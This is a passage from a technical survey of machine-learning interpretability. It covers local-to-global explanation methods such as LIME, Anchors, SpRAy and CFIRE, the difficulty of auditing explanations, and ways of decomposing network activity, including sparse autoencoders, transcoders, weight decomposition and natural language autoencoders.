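Zhang and colleagues found that many interactions recur across inputs. For a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs, a list of 100 interactions between parts of the face covered 83.0% of the strong interactions in a typical image. For motorbikes in three-dimensional scans, the figure was 68.7%. Such a list is closer to a global explanation than a separate account of each image is, but the percentages are shares of interactions, not of output variance.

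People also have to understand the interactions a method finds. In one test, SPEX recovered the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that this match doesn't show that people can understand SPEX's output, because the annotators marked a flat set of sentences, whereas SPEX returns logical combinations.

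Interactions also make explanations harder to compute. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies models explicitly built as sums of small neural networks, each of which takes one or a few features. A natural explanation of a decision is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee it. Once the sum includes interactions, even if each involves only a small, fixed number of features, finding that set is harder than the usual NP-hard problems under standard assumptions. It becomes manageable again if the interacting features fall into small separate clusters. Having few interactions doesn't ensure this, since 19 of the 190 possible pairs among 20 features can link them all in a single chain.

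## Building a global account from local explanations

A local explanation only has to match the model on one case, or on cases close to it, so it can be short even when the model is complicated. Many such explanations together might describe the whole model, depending on how far each one holds beyond its own case and how the analyst chooses and combines them.

### How far one explanation reaches

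LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a small linear model around a single input. For a text, it deletes random subsets of the words, runs the model on each altered text and fits a weighted sum of the words to the outputs. Alterations that stay close to the original count for more. LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

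where $x$ is the original text, $z$ is an altered one, $z'$ records which words remain, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighborhood. It also caps the number of words with a nonzero weight, so that a person can read the result.

The explanation can depend heavily on the width of the neighborhood. The lending model approves an unflagged high earner. Changing only the income or only the flag turns the approval into a refusal, and changing both restores it. Suppose the applicant's own file has a weight of 1, each file with one change has 1/3, and the file with both changes has 1/9. The best linear fit then gives the high income and the missing flag a score of 0.5 each in favor of approval. A narrower neighborhood pushes both scores toward 1. Equal weights on all four files lower both scores to 0, so neither feature seems to matter.

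LIME also doesn't state where its explanation stops applying. To fix this, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the linear model with an if-then rule $A$ that has two stated properties:

$$\text{precision}=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A\big),\qquad \text{coverage}=P\big(z\text{ satisfies }A\big).$$

In the lending model, the rule "high income, so approve" has 90% precision and 50% coverage. Adding the condition "no flag" raises the precision to 100% and lowers the coverage to 45%. Four rules with 100% precision, which apply to 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% of applicants, together cover everyone.

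The Anchors algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It uses its model calls on the candidates it cannot yet tell apart. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold with high confidence. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold at 95%, which would force the rule for an unflagged high earner to include "no flag". With a threshold of 85%, "high income" would be enough, and the explanations for nine in ten high earners would omit the flag. The rule for a flagged high earner would then contradict those explanations.

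In tests with three types of model on three tabular data sets, the rules had an average precision of 93% to almost 100% on new cases. Simulated users who applied LIME's linear models to every new case predicted the output correctly only 66% to 81% of the time, and real people also apply local explanations too widely. To be this precise, the rules have to be narrow. An average rule covered 17% to 29% of cases for models that predicted loan defaults, but only 1% to 7% for models that predicted whether released prisoners would be re-arrested. For one income prediction close to the decision boundary, the rule needed nine conditions, so it applies to few other people.

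### Choosing which cases to explain

The simplest way to get from local explanations to the whole model is to read several of them. If an analyst explains ten randomly chosen lending decisions, there is about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that none of the applicants has a flag. The explanations may then include "no flag" as a condition, but they do not show what happens to applicants who have one. Only about 15% of samples of ten include all four rules. The analyst needs 29 explanations to be 95% sure of including a flagged applicant, and about 3,000 to be equally sure of including a type of applicant that makes up one in 1,000.

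SP-LIME, from the same paper as LIME, selects the cases deliberately. It first runs LIME on every candidate and records the absolute weight $W_{ij}$ of feature $j$ in explanation $i$. Each feature gets an importance $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. A set of cases $V$ then scores the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[W_{ij}>0\text{ for some }i\in V\big]\,I_j.$$

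SP-LIME repeatedly adds the case that raises this score most until it reaches the number of cases a person is willing to read. The chosen set always achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for that number of cases.

However, the score measures coverage of features rather than inputs. With the LIME weights calculated above, every applicant's explanation gives income and the flag a weight of 0.5 each, so choosing any one applicant gives the full score. Counting "high income", "low income", "flag" and "no flag" as four separate features helps only a little. SP-LIME might then choose an unflagged high earner and a flagged low earner, whose explanations together mention all four features. Both applicants got their loans, so the reader would see two of the four rules and no refusals. Adding a third case could not raise the score.

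Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on two classifiers that sort texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first relied on accidental clues such as email headers, and its accuracy was 94.0% on the original test data but 57.3% on new websites. The second, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Groups of 100 people without machine-learning expertise looked at explanations of six documents and chose the classifier they expected to work better. With randomly chosen documents, 75% chose correctly, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), and choosing the documents with SP-LIME raised that share considerably. People could succeed at this task by noticing that one classifier used accidental clues, without knowing everything that either classifier does.

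For Anchors, the researchers changed the score to the number of validation cases that the chosen rules cover. In the lending model, this score selects the two large rules first, and coverage rises from 45% with one rule to 90%, 95% and 100% with two, three and four. For one of the re-arrest models, an average rule covered 4.8% of the cases, and ten selected rules together covered about half, leaving the rest without an explanation.

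Both versions require an explanation of every candidate before selecting any. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network, so 1,000 candidate images would have taken almost a week. Selection also can't find a rare rule that applies to none of the candidates.

### Sorting explanations into strategies

An analyst can compute thousands of explanations and look for groups among them, instead of picking a few. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers with a method called SpRAy. It begins with a heatmap for each image, which divides the classifier's output among the pixels. For a neural network, the analyst computes the heatmap by working backward from the output through the layers of neurons, which are units that each output a single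 number. The analyst splits each neuron's share of the output among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and measures how similar they are. It then groups them by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are well separated. A person then looks at each group to see what its heatmaps have in common.

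SpRAy found four groups among the photographs that one classifier labelled "horse". In one group, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, they highlighted a source tag in the corner of the photograph, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". In a second classifier, this one a neural network, SpRAy revealed that some "aeroplane" decisions relied on the padding added at the edges to make pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

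The pasted tag is stronger evidence than the clusters, because a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but leaves the analyst to guess what the classifier detects there. SpRAy outputs a list of suspected strategies, with no rule for predicting which one the classifier will apply to a new picture. In the original method, people also had to work out the group structure by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger data sets by plotting the heatmaps on a two-dimensional map. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), SpRAy separated decisions based on color from decisions based on shape, but the test was easy because half of the training images of the digit 0 were red.

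Clustering can only separate decisions whose explanations differ. Clustering by Shapley values puts the lending model's applicants into four groups, one for each combination of income and flag. In the LIME scores above, both features score 0.5 for every approved applicant and −0.5 for every refused one, so clustering those scores would only separate approved applicants from refused ones.

SpRAy's groups can also contain very different inputs. In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for groups whose inputs are close together and whose explanations are similar. Their algorithm picks random inputs as centers and assigns every input to the nearest center. It recomputes each local explanation using only the inputs in the same group, then averages these explanations to get the group's explanation. It then moves, adds or removes centers to make the explanations within groups more alike,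 and repeats until the result stops improving.

Recomputing the explanations removes the influence of inputs outside the group. Among unflagged applicants alone, a high income has a Shapley value of 0.5 instead of 0.45, and the flag contributes nothing because nobody has one. But if the algorithm divided the applicants by both income and flag, the output would be constant within each of the four groups, and every contribution would be zero. The explanations would fit their groups perfectly, but only the boundaries between groups would show how the output depends on income and the flag. CohEx defines those boundaries by distance to a center, which is harder to read than a rule.

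On a model of hourly bike rentals, the average squared difference between local explanations and their group's explanation was 0.32 for CohEx, 0.48 for a version of CohEx that doesn't recompute the explanations, and 1.16 for REPID, which forms groups with a tree. This measure favors CohEx because CohEx can change the explanations as well as the groups. Repeated runs of CohEx also produced different groups, with an average agreement of 44% on a scale where 0% means chance agreement and 100% means identical groupings. Runs of REPID agreed 100%. Two analysts using CohEx could therefore get quite different accounts of the same model.

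### Merging local rules

Rules can be combined into larger rules. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi et al., 2018) proposes extracting a local explanation for each decision and merging these into a global one. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes a later method, GLocalX, which hierarchically aggregates similar local explanations.

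Any such procedure has to give up some precision to produce a shorter account. The lending model's two exact rules for high earners differ in one condition and in their outcome. A procedure that tolerates some errors could replace both with "high income, so approve", and likewise merge the rules for low earners into one. The two resulting rules cover everyone with 90% precision. They are also the same as the one-split tree that an analyst could have fitted directly to the whole model, so after enough merging the local explanations have added nothing.

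*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious procedure. For each case the model assigns to a given class, the procedure lists the features that a local method such as LIME marks as important. It then finds combinations of features that recur in at least 1% of the lists for that class. For each combination, it draws the smallest box, with a lower and an upper limit on every feature, that contains the cases whose lists include that combination. If the box also contains too many cases from other classes, a small decision tree splits it. Finally, the procedure repeatedly picks the box that covers the most cases not yet covered.

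The boxes have limits on every side, so the rules don't extend beyond the observed cases, but they leave some cases uncovered. For a model of blood donation, CFIRE produced two rules. One predicts no donation if "amount" is between 250 and 4,250. The other predicts a donation if "recency" is between 1 and 4 and "amount" is between 1,250 and 8,500. Both apply to someone with a recency of 3 and an amount of 2,000, so CFIRE uses the rule with the better record. Neither applies to someone with a recency of 10 and an amount of 5,000.

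Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 data sets. It outperformed Anchors on 13 of the data sets when both had the same number of rules, although on five of them the difference was within the variation between networks. With no limit on the number of rules, Anchors did better on eight data sets but needed up to three times as many rules. The researchers call a set of rules complete if it has at least one rule for every class and is more precise than chance, so a complete set can still leave many inputs uncovered.

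### Explanations from one unbuilt tree

In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021), each local explanation is a path through the same decision tree, which approximates the model over all inputs. The explanations therefore agree from the start, and an analyst doesn't have to reconcile them by merging. The tree can be far too large to build. With 30 levels of questions, it would have over a billion leaves, but explaining one input takes only the 30 questions on its path.

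The algorithm chooses each question by measuring how often the output changes when some of the features are randomly redrawn. It then picks the feature that, once fixed, reduces this instability the most. The theory assumes yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely, so half of the lending applicants would have a flag. Suppose the application form also has 18 features that the model ignores. If each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the decision changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing either income or the flag lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 9.5%. The algorithm therefore picks income and the flag first. In this population, no single condition raises a rule's precision above 50%, so a greedy search for precision, like the one in Anchors, has no basis for its first choice. It may add all 18 irrelevant features before it finds both relevant ones.

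Blanc and colleagues prove that, for most inputs, the features on the path almost determine the output. The limit on how many features are needed depends on the average number it takes to determine an output completely, and on two tolerances: the error $\varepsilon$ allowed in an explanation and the share $\delta$ of inputs for which the method may fail. It doesn't depend on the model's total number of features. The guarantee is weak in practice because the limit derived in the proof grows at least as fast as $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^{27}$, which is $10^{54}$ when both tolerances are 10%. Much shorter paths may be enough for real models, but the paper reports no experiments.

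Since every input follows exactly one path, two explanations from the tree can't give conflicting rules for the same input. An analyst can also build the top few levels of the tree to see which features matter for the most inputs. But most of the tree still goes unread, because a path with ten questions covers one input in 1,024, so 100 such paths cover less than 10% of all inputs.

### The cost of checking

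A company that explains its own decisions may have reason to supply flattering explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how much data outsiders would need to detect this. In their setting, each explanation is a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model there. The auditor receives a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose rule disagrees with the model on more than a fraction $\gamma$ of the region.

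The answer depends mainly on $\lambda$, the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. One theorem shows that the required sample grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. For any auditor with a smaller sample, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. A second theorem gives a method that succeeds with about

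$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the tolerated errors in the threshold and in the estimate. The lower bound assumes a two-class model, very small regions and data with some continuous variation. It counts cases, not computing time, so it needs no unproved assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

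The smallest exact rules in the lending model each cover 5% of applicants, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 50 people for each rule. Regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data lying on three nested spheres. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer spheres. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either errs on at least a sixth of the cases in that region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population in $d$ dimensions. In 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion.

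These auditors can't choose their cases. Someone who can query the model freely could generate inputs inside a region and compare the model's answers with the explanation, though the comparison wouldn't mean much unless the inputs were realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even a successful audit would only show that the explanations match the model's decisions in their regions, and they can still mislead in other ways.

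### When the global question is easier

It seems obvious that explaining every decision must be harder than explaining one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that for some models and some kinds of explanation, the reverse is true. One kind is the smallest sufficient set of features. For a single decision, this is the smallest set whose current values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. For the whole model, it is the smallest set that determines the output for every input. The difficulty of finding each depends on the model:

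| Model | Smallest set for one decision | Smallest set for every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | fast | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | fast |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

"Fast" means that running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. No fast algorithm exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are probably harder still. The results concern worst cases for models with yes-or-no features. They count every combination of features as a possible input, including those that never occur.

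To explain a single decision of a linear classifier, an analyst can rank the features by their contribution and take the largest until the others can no longer change the outcome. To explain all of the classifier's decisions, the analyst has to find out whether a feature with a tiny weight could ever change a decision, which may require searching through the possible sums of the other weights.

With trees and networks, the local problem is harder because one decision can have very many minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least ten of twenty criteria. For an applicant who meets all twenty, any ten are enough, which gives 184,756 equally short explanations. The whole model has only one minimal sufficient set, and it contains all twenty criteria. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global set is always unique. An analyst can therefore find it by trying to drop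 each feature once, in any order. For a neural network, each attempt requires one run of a verification program, which may be slow.

The global set is easier to find partly because it contains so little information. A feature belongs to it if changing that feature alone would reverse the decision for at least one input. For the lending model, the set includes income and the flag but not how the two combine.

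## Splitting a network's activity into learned features

Nearly all the methods so far treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs, so they cannot distinguish two models that reach the same answers by different computations. Distinguishing them requires explaining the network's internal activity, which in a language model consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every word at every layer.

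### Why researchers look beyond single neurons

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2). The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

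Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain an activation by describing what each neuron responds to. The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space of activations. A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some must overlap, and each neuron then takes part in many of them.

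Overlap does little harm if the features are rarely present together. One number can hold two rare features if the first makes it positive and the second makes it negative. The positive part then gives the first feature and the negative part the second, with errors only when both are present. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of reading recovers almost all the variation in both features as they become rarer, whereas a purely linear one leaves at least half of each unexplained. It is still a hypothesis that large trained networks work this way, and some researchers argued against it in 2026. Neurons would respond to several features even without overlap if the features were perpendicular but their directions didn't line up with single neurons.

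### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, an analyst should be able to find the directions by looking for a long list of them from which a few at a time are enough to rebuild any activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns such a list. It takes an activation $x$ and computes a code $z$ that has many more entries than $x$, most of them zero. It then adds up the directions in the code, each multiplied by its entry:

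$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex+b),\qquad \hat x=Dz+c,\qquad e=x-\hat x.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $D$ are the directions of the learned features, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $e$ is the residual. Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|,$$

where the first term penalizes the residual and the second penalizes codes with many or large entries.

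Suppose an activation has two numbers and three learned features point in directions 120° apart. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 2, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. If the first and second features are both present with a strength of 2, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The reconstruction then points in the right direction but is half as long as the activation, which leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length in the residual.

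The penalty also introduces error by making the autoencoder understate even the features it has found correctly. With $\lambda=0.4$, the loss for a single feature of strength 2 is $(2-z)^2+0.4z$, which is lowest at $z=1.8$. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in this training rewards features that people can understand. A person or, more often, another language model has to guess a label for each feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly. The label may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to, in which case it may fail on different data.

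### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the network computed it. A transcoder reads the vector $x$ that goes into an MLP and predicts the vector $y$ that comes out, again through a sparse code:

$$z=\mathcal{S}(Ex),\qquad y\approx Dz,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ keeps only a few entries. An autoencoder for the same place would compute its code from $y$ itself. Each feature of a transcoder is therefore a small rule, which adds a fixed vector to the output whenever it detects a certain pattern in the input. A skip transcoder adds an ordinary linear map from $x$ to $y$, and a cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of all later MLPs as well. None of them explains the attention steps, so they leave out how the network decides which earlier tokens to draw on.

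### What the residual costs

The simplest measure of the residual is the share of variance it contains:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. It can be very small in a narrow domain. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a residual of only 0.22% for an autoencoder with 8,192 features trained on images of aircraft.

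The other measure is behavioral. The analyst replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, runs the rest of the network as usual and records how much worse it predicts the next token. This is measured by the loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, an early collection, reports a loss of 3.3 for GPT-2 Small. Its autoencoders for layers 7 to 11 explain 91% to 93% of the variance, and inserting one of them raises the loss to between 3.45 and 3.57. Of these five, the autoencoder that explains the most variance also raises the loss the most.

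The two measures can disagree because squared error weights a direction by how much the activity varies along it, regardless of its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 features to represent the direction with the most variance, although that direction had no effect on the output beyond the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the output used two features for it. They also report an experiment by Gurnee and others on vectors that represent concepts. A component with 6% to 7% of the variance, built from directions that affect which words the model produces, seemed to account for most of the vectors' effect on the output. Swapping this component for that of another concept brought the second concept into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector.

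Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered,

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{rec}}-L}{L_{\text{abl}}-L},$$

where $L$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_{\text{abl}}$ the loss after an ablation of the same activations, which means switching them off or replacing them with other values. The choice of ablation matters a great deal. If it leaves GPT-2 guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens, $L_{\text{abl}}$ is 10.8, and the worst of the five autoencoders recovers 96%. If a milder ablation raises the loss only to 5, the same autoencoder recovers 84%. Some papers set the activations to zero and others set them to their average, so their percentages aren't comparable.

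In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq objected that loss recovered overstates the quality of a reconstruction even when papers state the baseline. A model's loss falls quickly early in training, while it learns common words and phrases, and later improvements take far more computation. A rise in loss of a few tenths can therefore undo most of the training. Bushnaq proposed measuring how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the reconstruction inserted, as a percentage of the original model's training compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was 10%, for an autoencoder with 16 million features that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. Bushnaq guessed that most others would score between 1% and 10%, or worse. These figures are for a single layer, and following a computation through the network requires reconstructions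 at several.

Gao largely agreed, and had earlier remarked that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by the usual measure. But Gao also wanted to score explainability, meaning whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to be active. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also accepted that the damage is real and easy to overlook. Nanda doubted that researchers could find the right scaling curves for the conversion, and preferred to report the rise in loss directly. Nanda guessed that autoencoders could still be useful, and suggested that researchers test them on practical tasks. Both replies discuss what else to measure, and neither argues that coverage is high.

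### What the residual contains

If the residual were only a collection of rare features that the autoencoder had no room for, a larger one would eventually remove it. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They fitted the unexplained share of variance as

$$\mathrm{FVU}\approx 0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

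where $W$ is the number of learned features. By this formula, 16,000 features leave 31% unexplained and a million leave 22%. Getting to 20% would take about 16 million, and no number would get below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured.

Engels and colleagues then modeled what the residual contains. In their model, an activation contains features the autoencoder has learned, features it hasn't learned yet, and a dense component that no short list of features can express. The autoencoder also introduces errors of its own. A linear map from the activation should be able to predict the unlearned features and the dense component, because they are part of the activation, but the introduced errors should be harder to predict. Adding such a map's predictions to the reconstruction lowered the estimated floor from 18.6% to 12.2%, so about a third of the floor is linearly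 predictable.

This interpretation was tested on artificial activations built from features the autoencoder had already learned, with added noise standing in for the dense component. The two parts of the error mostly matched their supposed sources, though some of the noise may have ended up in the nonlinear part. The linear map doesn't make the residual easier to understand, since its output is another dense vector.

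*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with autoencoders trained only on clinical text. These autoencoders left a smaller residual than general-purpose ones, and less of it was linearly predictable. This suggests that part of the usual residual consists of specialist features that don't fit in a dictionary meant for all kinds of text. An analyst can recover these features by training on a single domain, but the dictionary then no longer covers other text.

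Other evidence suggests that some of the residual has no sparse structure. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their reconstruction errors. For GPT-2's activations, their exponent implies that doubling the number of features cuts the reducible error by about 16%, compared with only about 3% for random vectors of the same dimension. The error from any component of the activations that resembles random noise would therefore shrink very slowly as features are added. Shi and colleagues caution that the fitted constant isn't a proven limit for every method. A feature whose values lie along a curve, such as a count of the characters in a line, also takes many straight directions to approximate, but that alone doesn't prevent the error from eventually reaching zero.

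A small residual doesn't guarantee that the learned features are the ones the network uses, either. Korznikov and others, whose results the survey reviews, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 features on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, these designs explained 71% of the variance and matched 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them frequent ones. The results depend heavily on the design, since another type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions in the first test.

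### Larger dictionaries, error terms and larger units

The most direct remedy is to train a larger dictionary, but this takes a lot of compute. Training an open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. On Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, autoencoders of three sizes each explained at least 65% of the variance at a middle layer. Adding features can also make existing ones less reliable. In a comparison of seven designs, going from about 4,000 features to 65,000 improved reconstruction in all seven but worsened absorption in six. Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate feature for snakes activates instead, so the S feature's label is wrong for that word.

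Another remedy is to keep the reconstruction error as an extra term, so that the reconstruction plus the error equals the activation exactly. Researchers often do this when they trace how learned features combine to produce a behavior. But the error term has no interpretation, and the network may depend on it. In one study, removing these terms severely disrupted the model.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, argue that transcoders do damage because their units are too small. With 32 active features, a transcoder's output has to be a combination of 32 fixed vectors, although the MLP it imitates can vary in 768 dimensions or more. Their mixture of decoders selects a few whole linear maps instead:

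$$y\approx\sum_n a_n W_n^\top z=(C^\top a)*(D^\top z).$$

Here $z$ is a dense hidden vector like the one in the original MLP, $a$ is a sparse vector that selects among the maps $W_n$, and $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Storing 21,490 separate maps for one layer of GPT-2 would take 51 billion numbers, but about 19 million are enough because every map is a rescaled version of the same matrix $D$.

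They tested the method on four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, it raised the loss less than transcoders did, and its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. Its units were about as good as those of transcoders at detecting known topics and steering the model's text.

On the right-hand side of the formula, the sparse code determines only how much to scale each entry of $D^\top z$, a vector that comes from a dense computation much like the original MLP. A transcoder feature always contributes the same vector, but the contribution of one of these maps depends on thousands of unlabeled hidden values. The method preserves more of the model's behavior, but a reader still can't work out the output from the sparse code alone.

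### Decomposing the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders both add a second network whose parts need not correspond to anything in the first. Weight decomposition avoids this by dividing up the model's own parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^\top+\Delta.$$

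Each piece $U_cV_c^\top$ measures how far the incoming activation points along $V_c$ and adds that amount of $U_c$ to the output. Another network learns to estimate how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favors decompositions in which few pieces are important at a time and the others can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. This is stricter than requiring that all the unimportant pieces can be removed together. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both must count as important. Testing every combination is infeasible, so training uses random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage.

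Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. They report the damage as the share of the model's training compute at which it first reached the same loss, a unit Bushnaq had proposed two years earlier.

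| Pieces kept, without the remainder Δ | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| A random amount of each, at least equal to its importance | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every piece with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Every piece with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% shows only that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights. A short explanation of what the model does with a given token would list only the important pieces, so the relevant figures are 8% to 12%. The loss of 2.94 would count as recovering 97% of the loss if the baseline were a uniform guess among the model's 50,277 tokens.

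The researchers compare their results with the 10% for GPT-4 and note that theirs cover a whole model instead of one layer. That is an advance, but the models differ enormously in size, and the comparison assumes that both were about equally efficient in their use of training compute. The method also did less damage than transcoders with the same number of active units when each replaced all four MLPs. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on the same objective.

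The pieces labelled unimportant are not always safe to remove. The researchers searched for harmful combinations of removals and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They argue that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but these results show that the decomposition only partly meets its own condition. It does seem less arbitrary than a dictionary in one respect. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more features whenever more were available.

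Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extend weight decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. They tie each piece of a weight matrix to the learned features it reads or writes, and train the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the whole model's. The method therefore takes less compute and the pieces are easier to label, but the decomposition probably has difficulty describing activity that the learned features miss.

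### Putting activity into words

A learned feature is a numbered direction that someone still has to label. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use English text as the code instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of the model they want to explain. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces a vector. Training minimizes

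$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(t)\rVert^2,\qquad t\sim V(h),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $V$ the verbalizer, $t$ its text and $R$ the reconstructor.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At that stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Joint training raised this to between 60% and 80% for three Claude models. Little more than a summary of what the model has just read is therefore enough to reach about half of the final score.

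The other 20% to 40% of the variance at this layer is lost in the translation into English. The text may not explain even the variance that is recovered, because the reconstructor is also a language model and can fill in a great deal from a few clues. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, much as a shelf mark lets a librarian find a book without describing its contents. Two experiments cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) support this argument. Chalnev found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at detecting what the activations contained. Zhang and Turner trained a verbalizer to begin with implausible claims, and after the usual training it reached 68% of variance explained, compared with 70% for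 the standard version.

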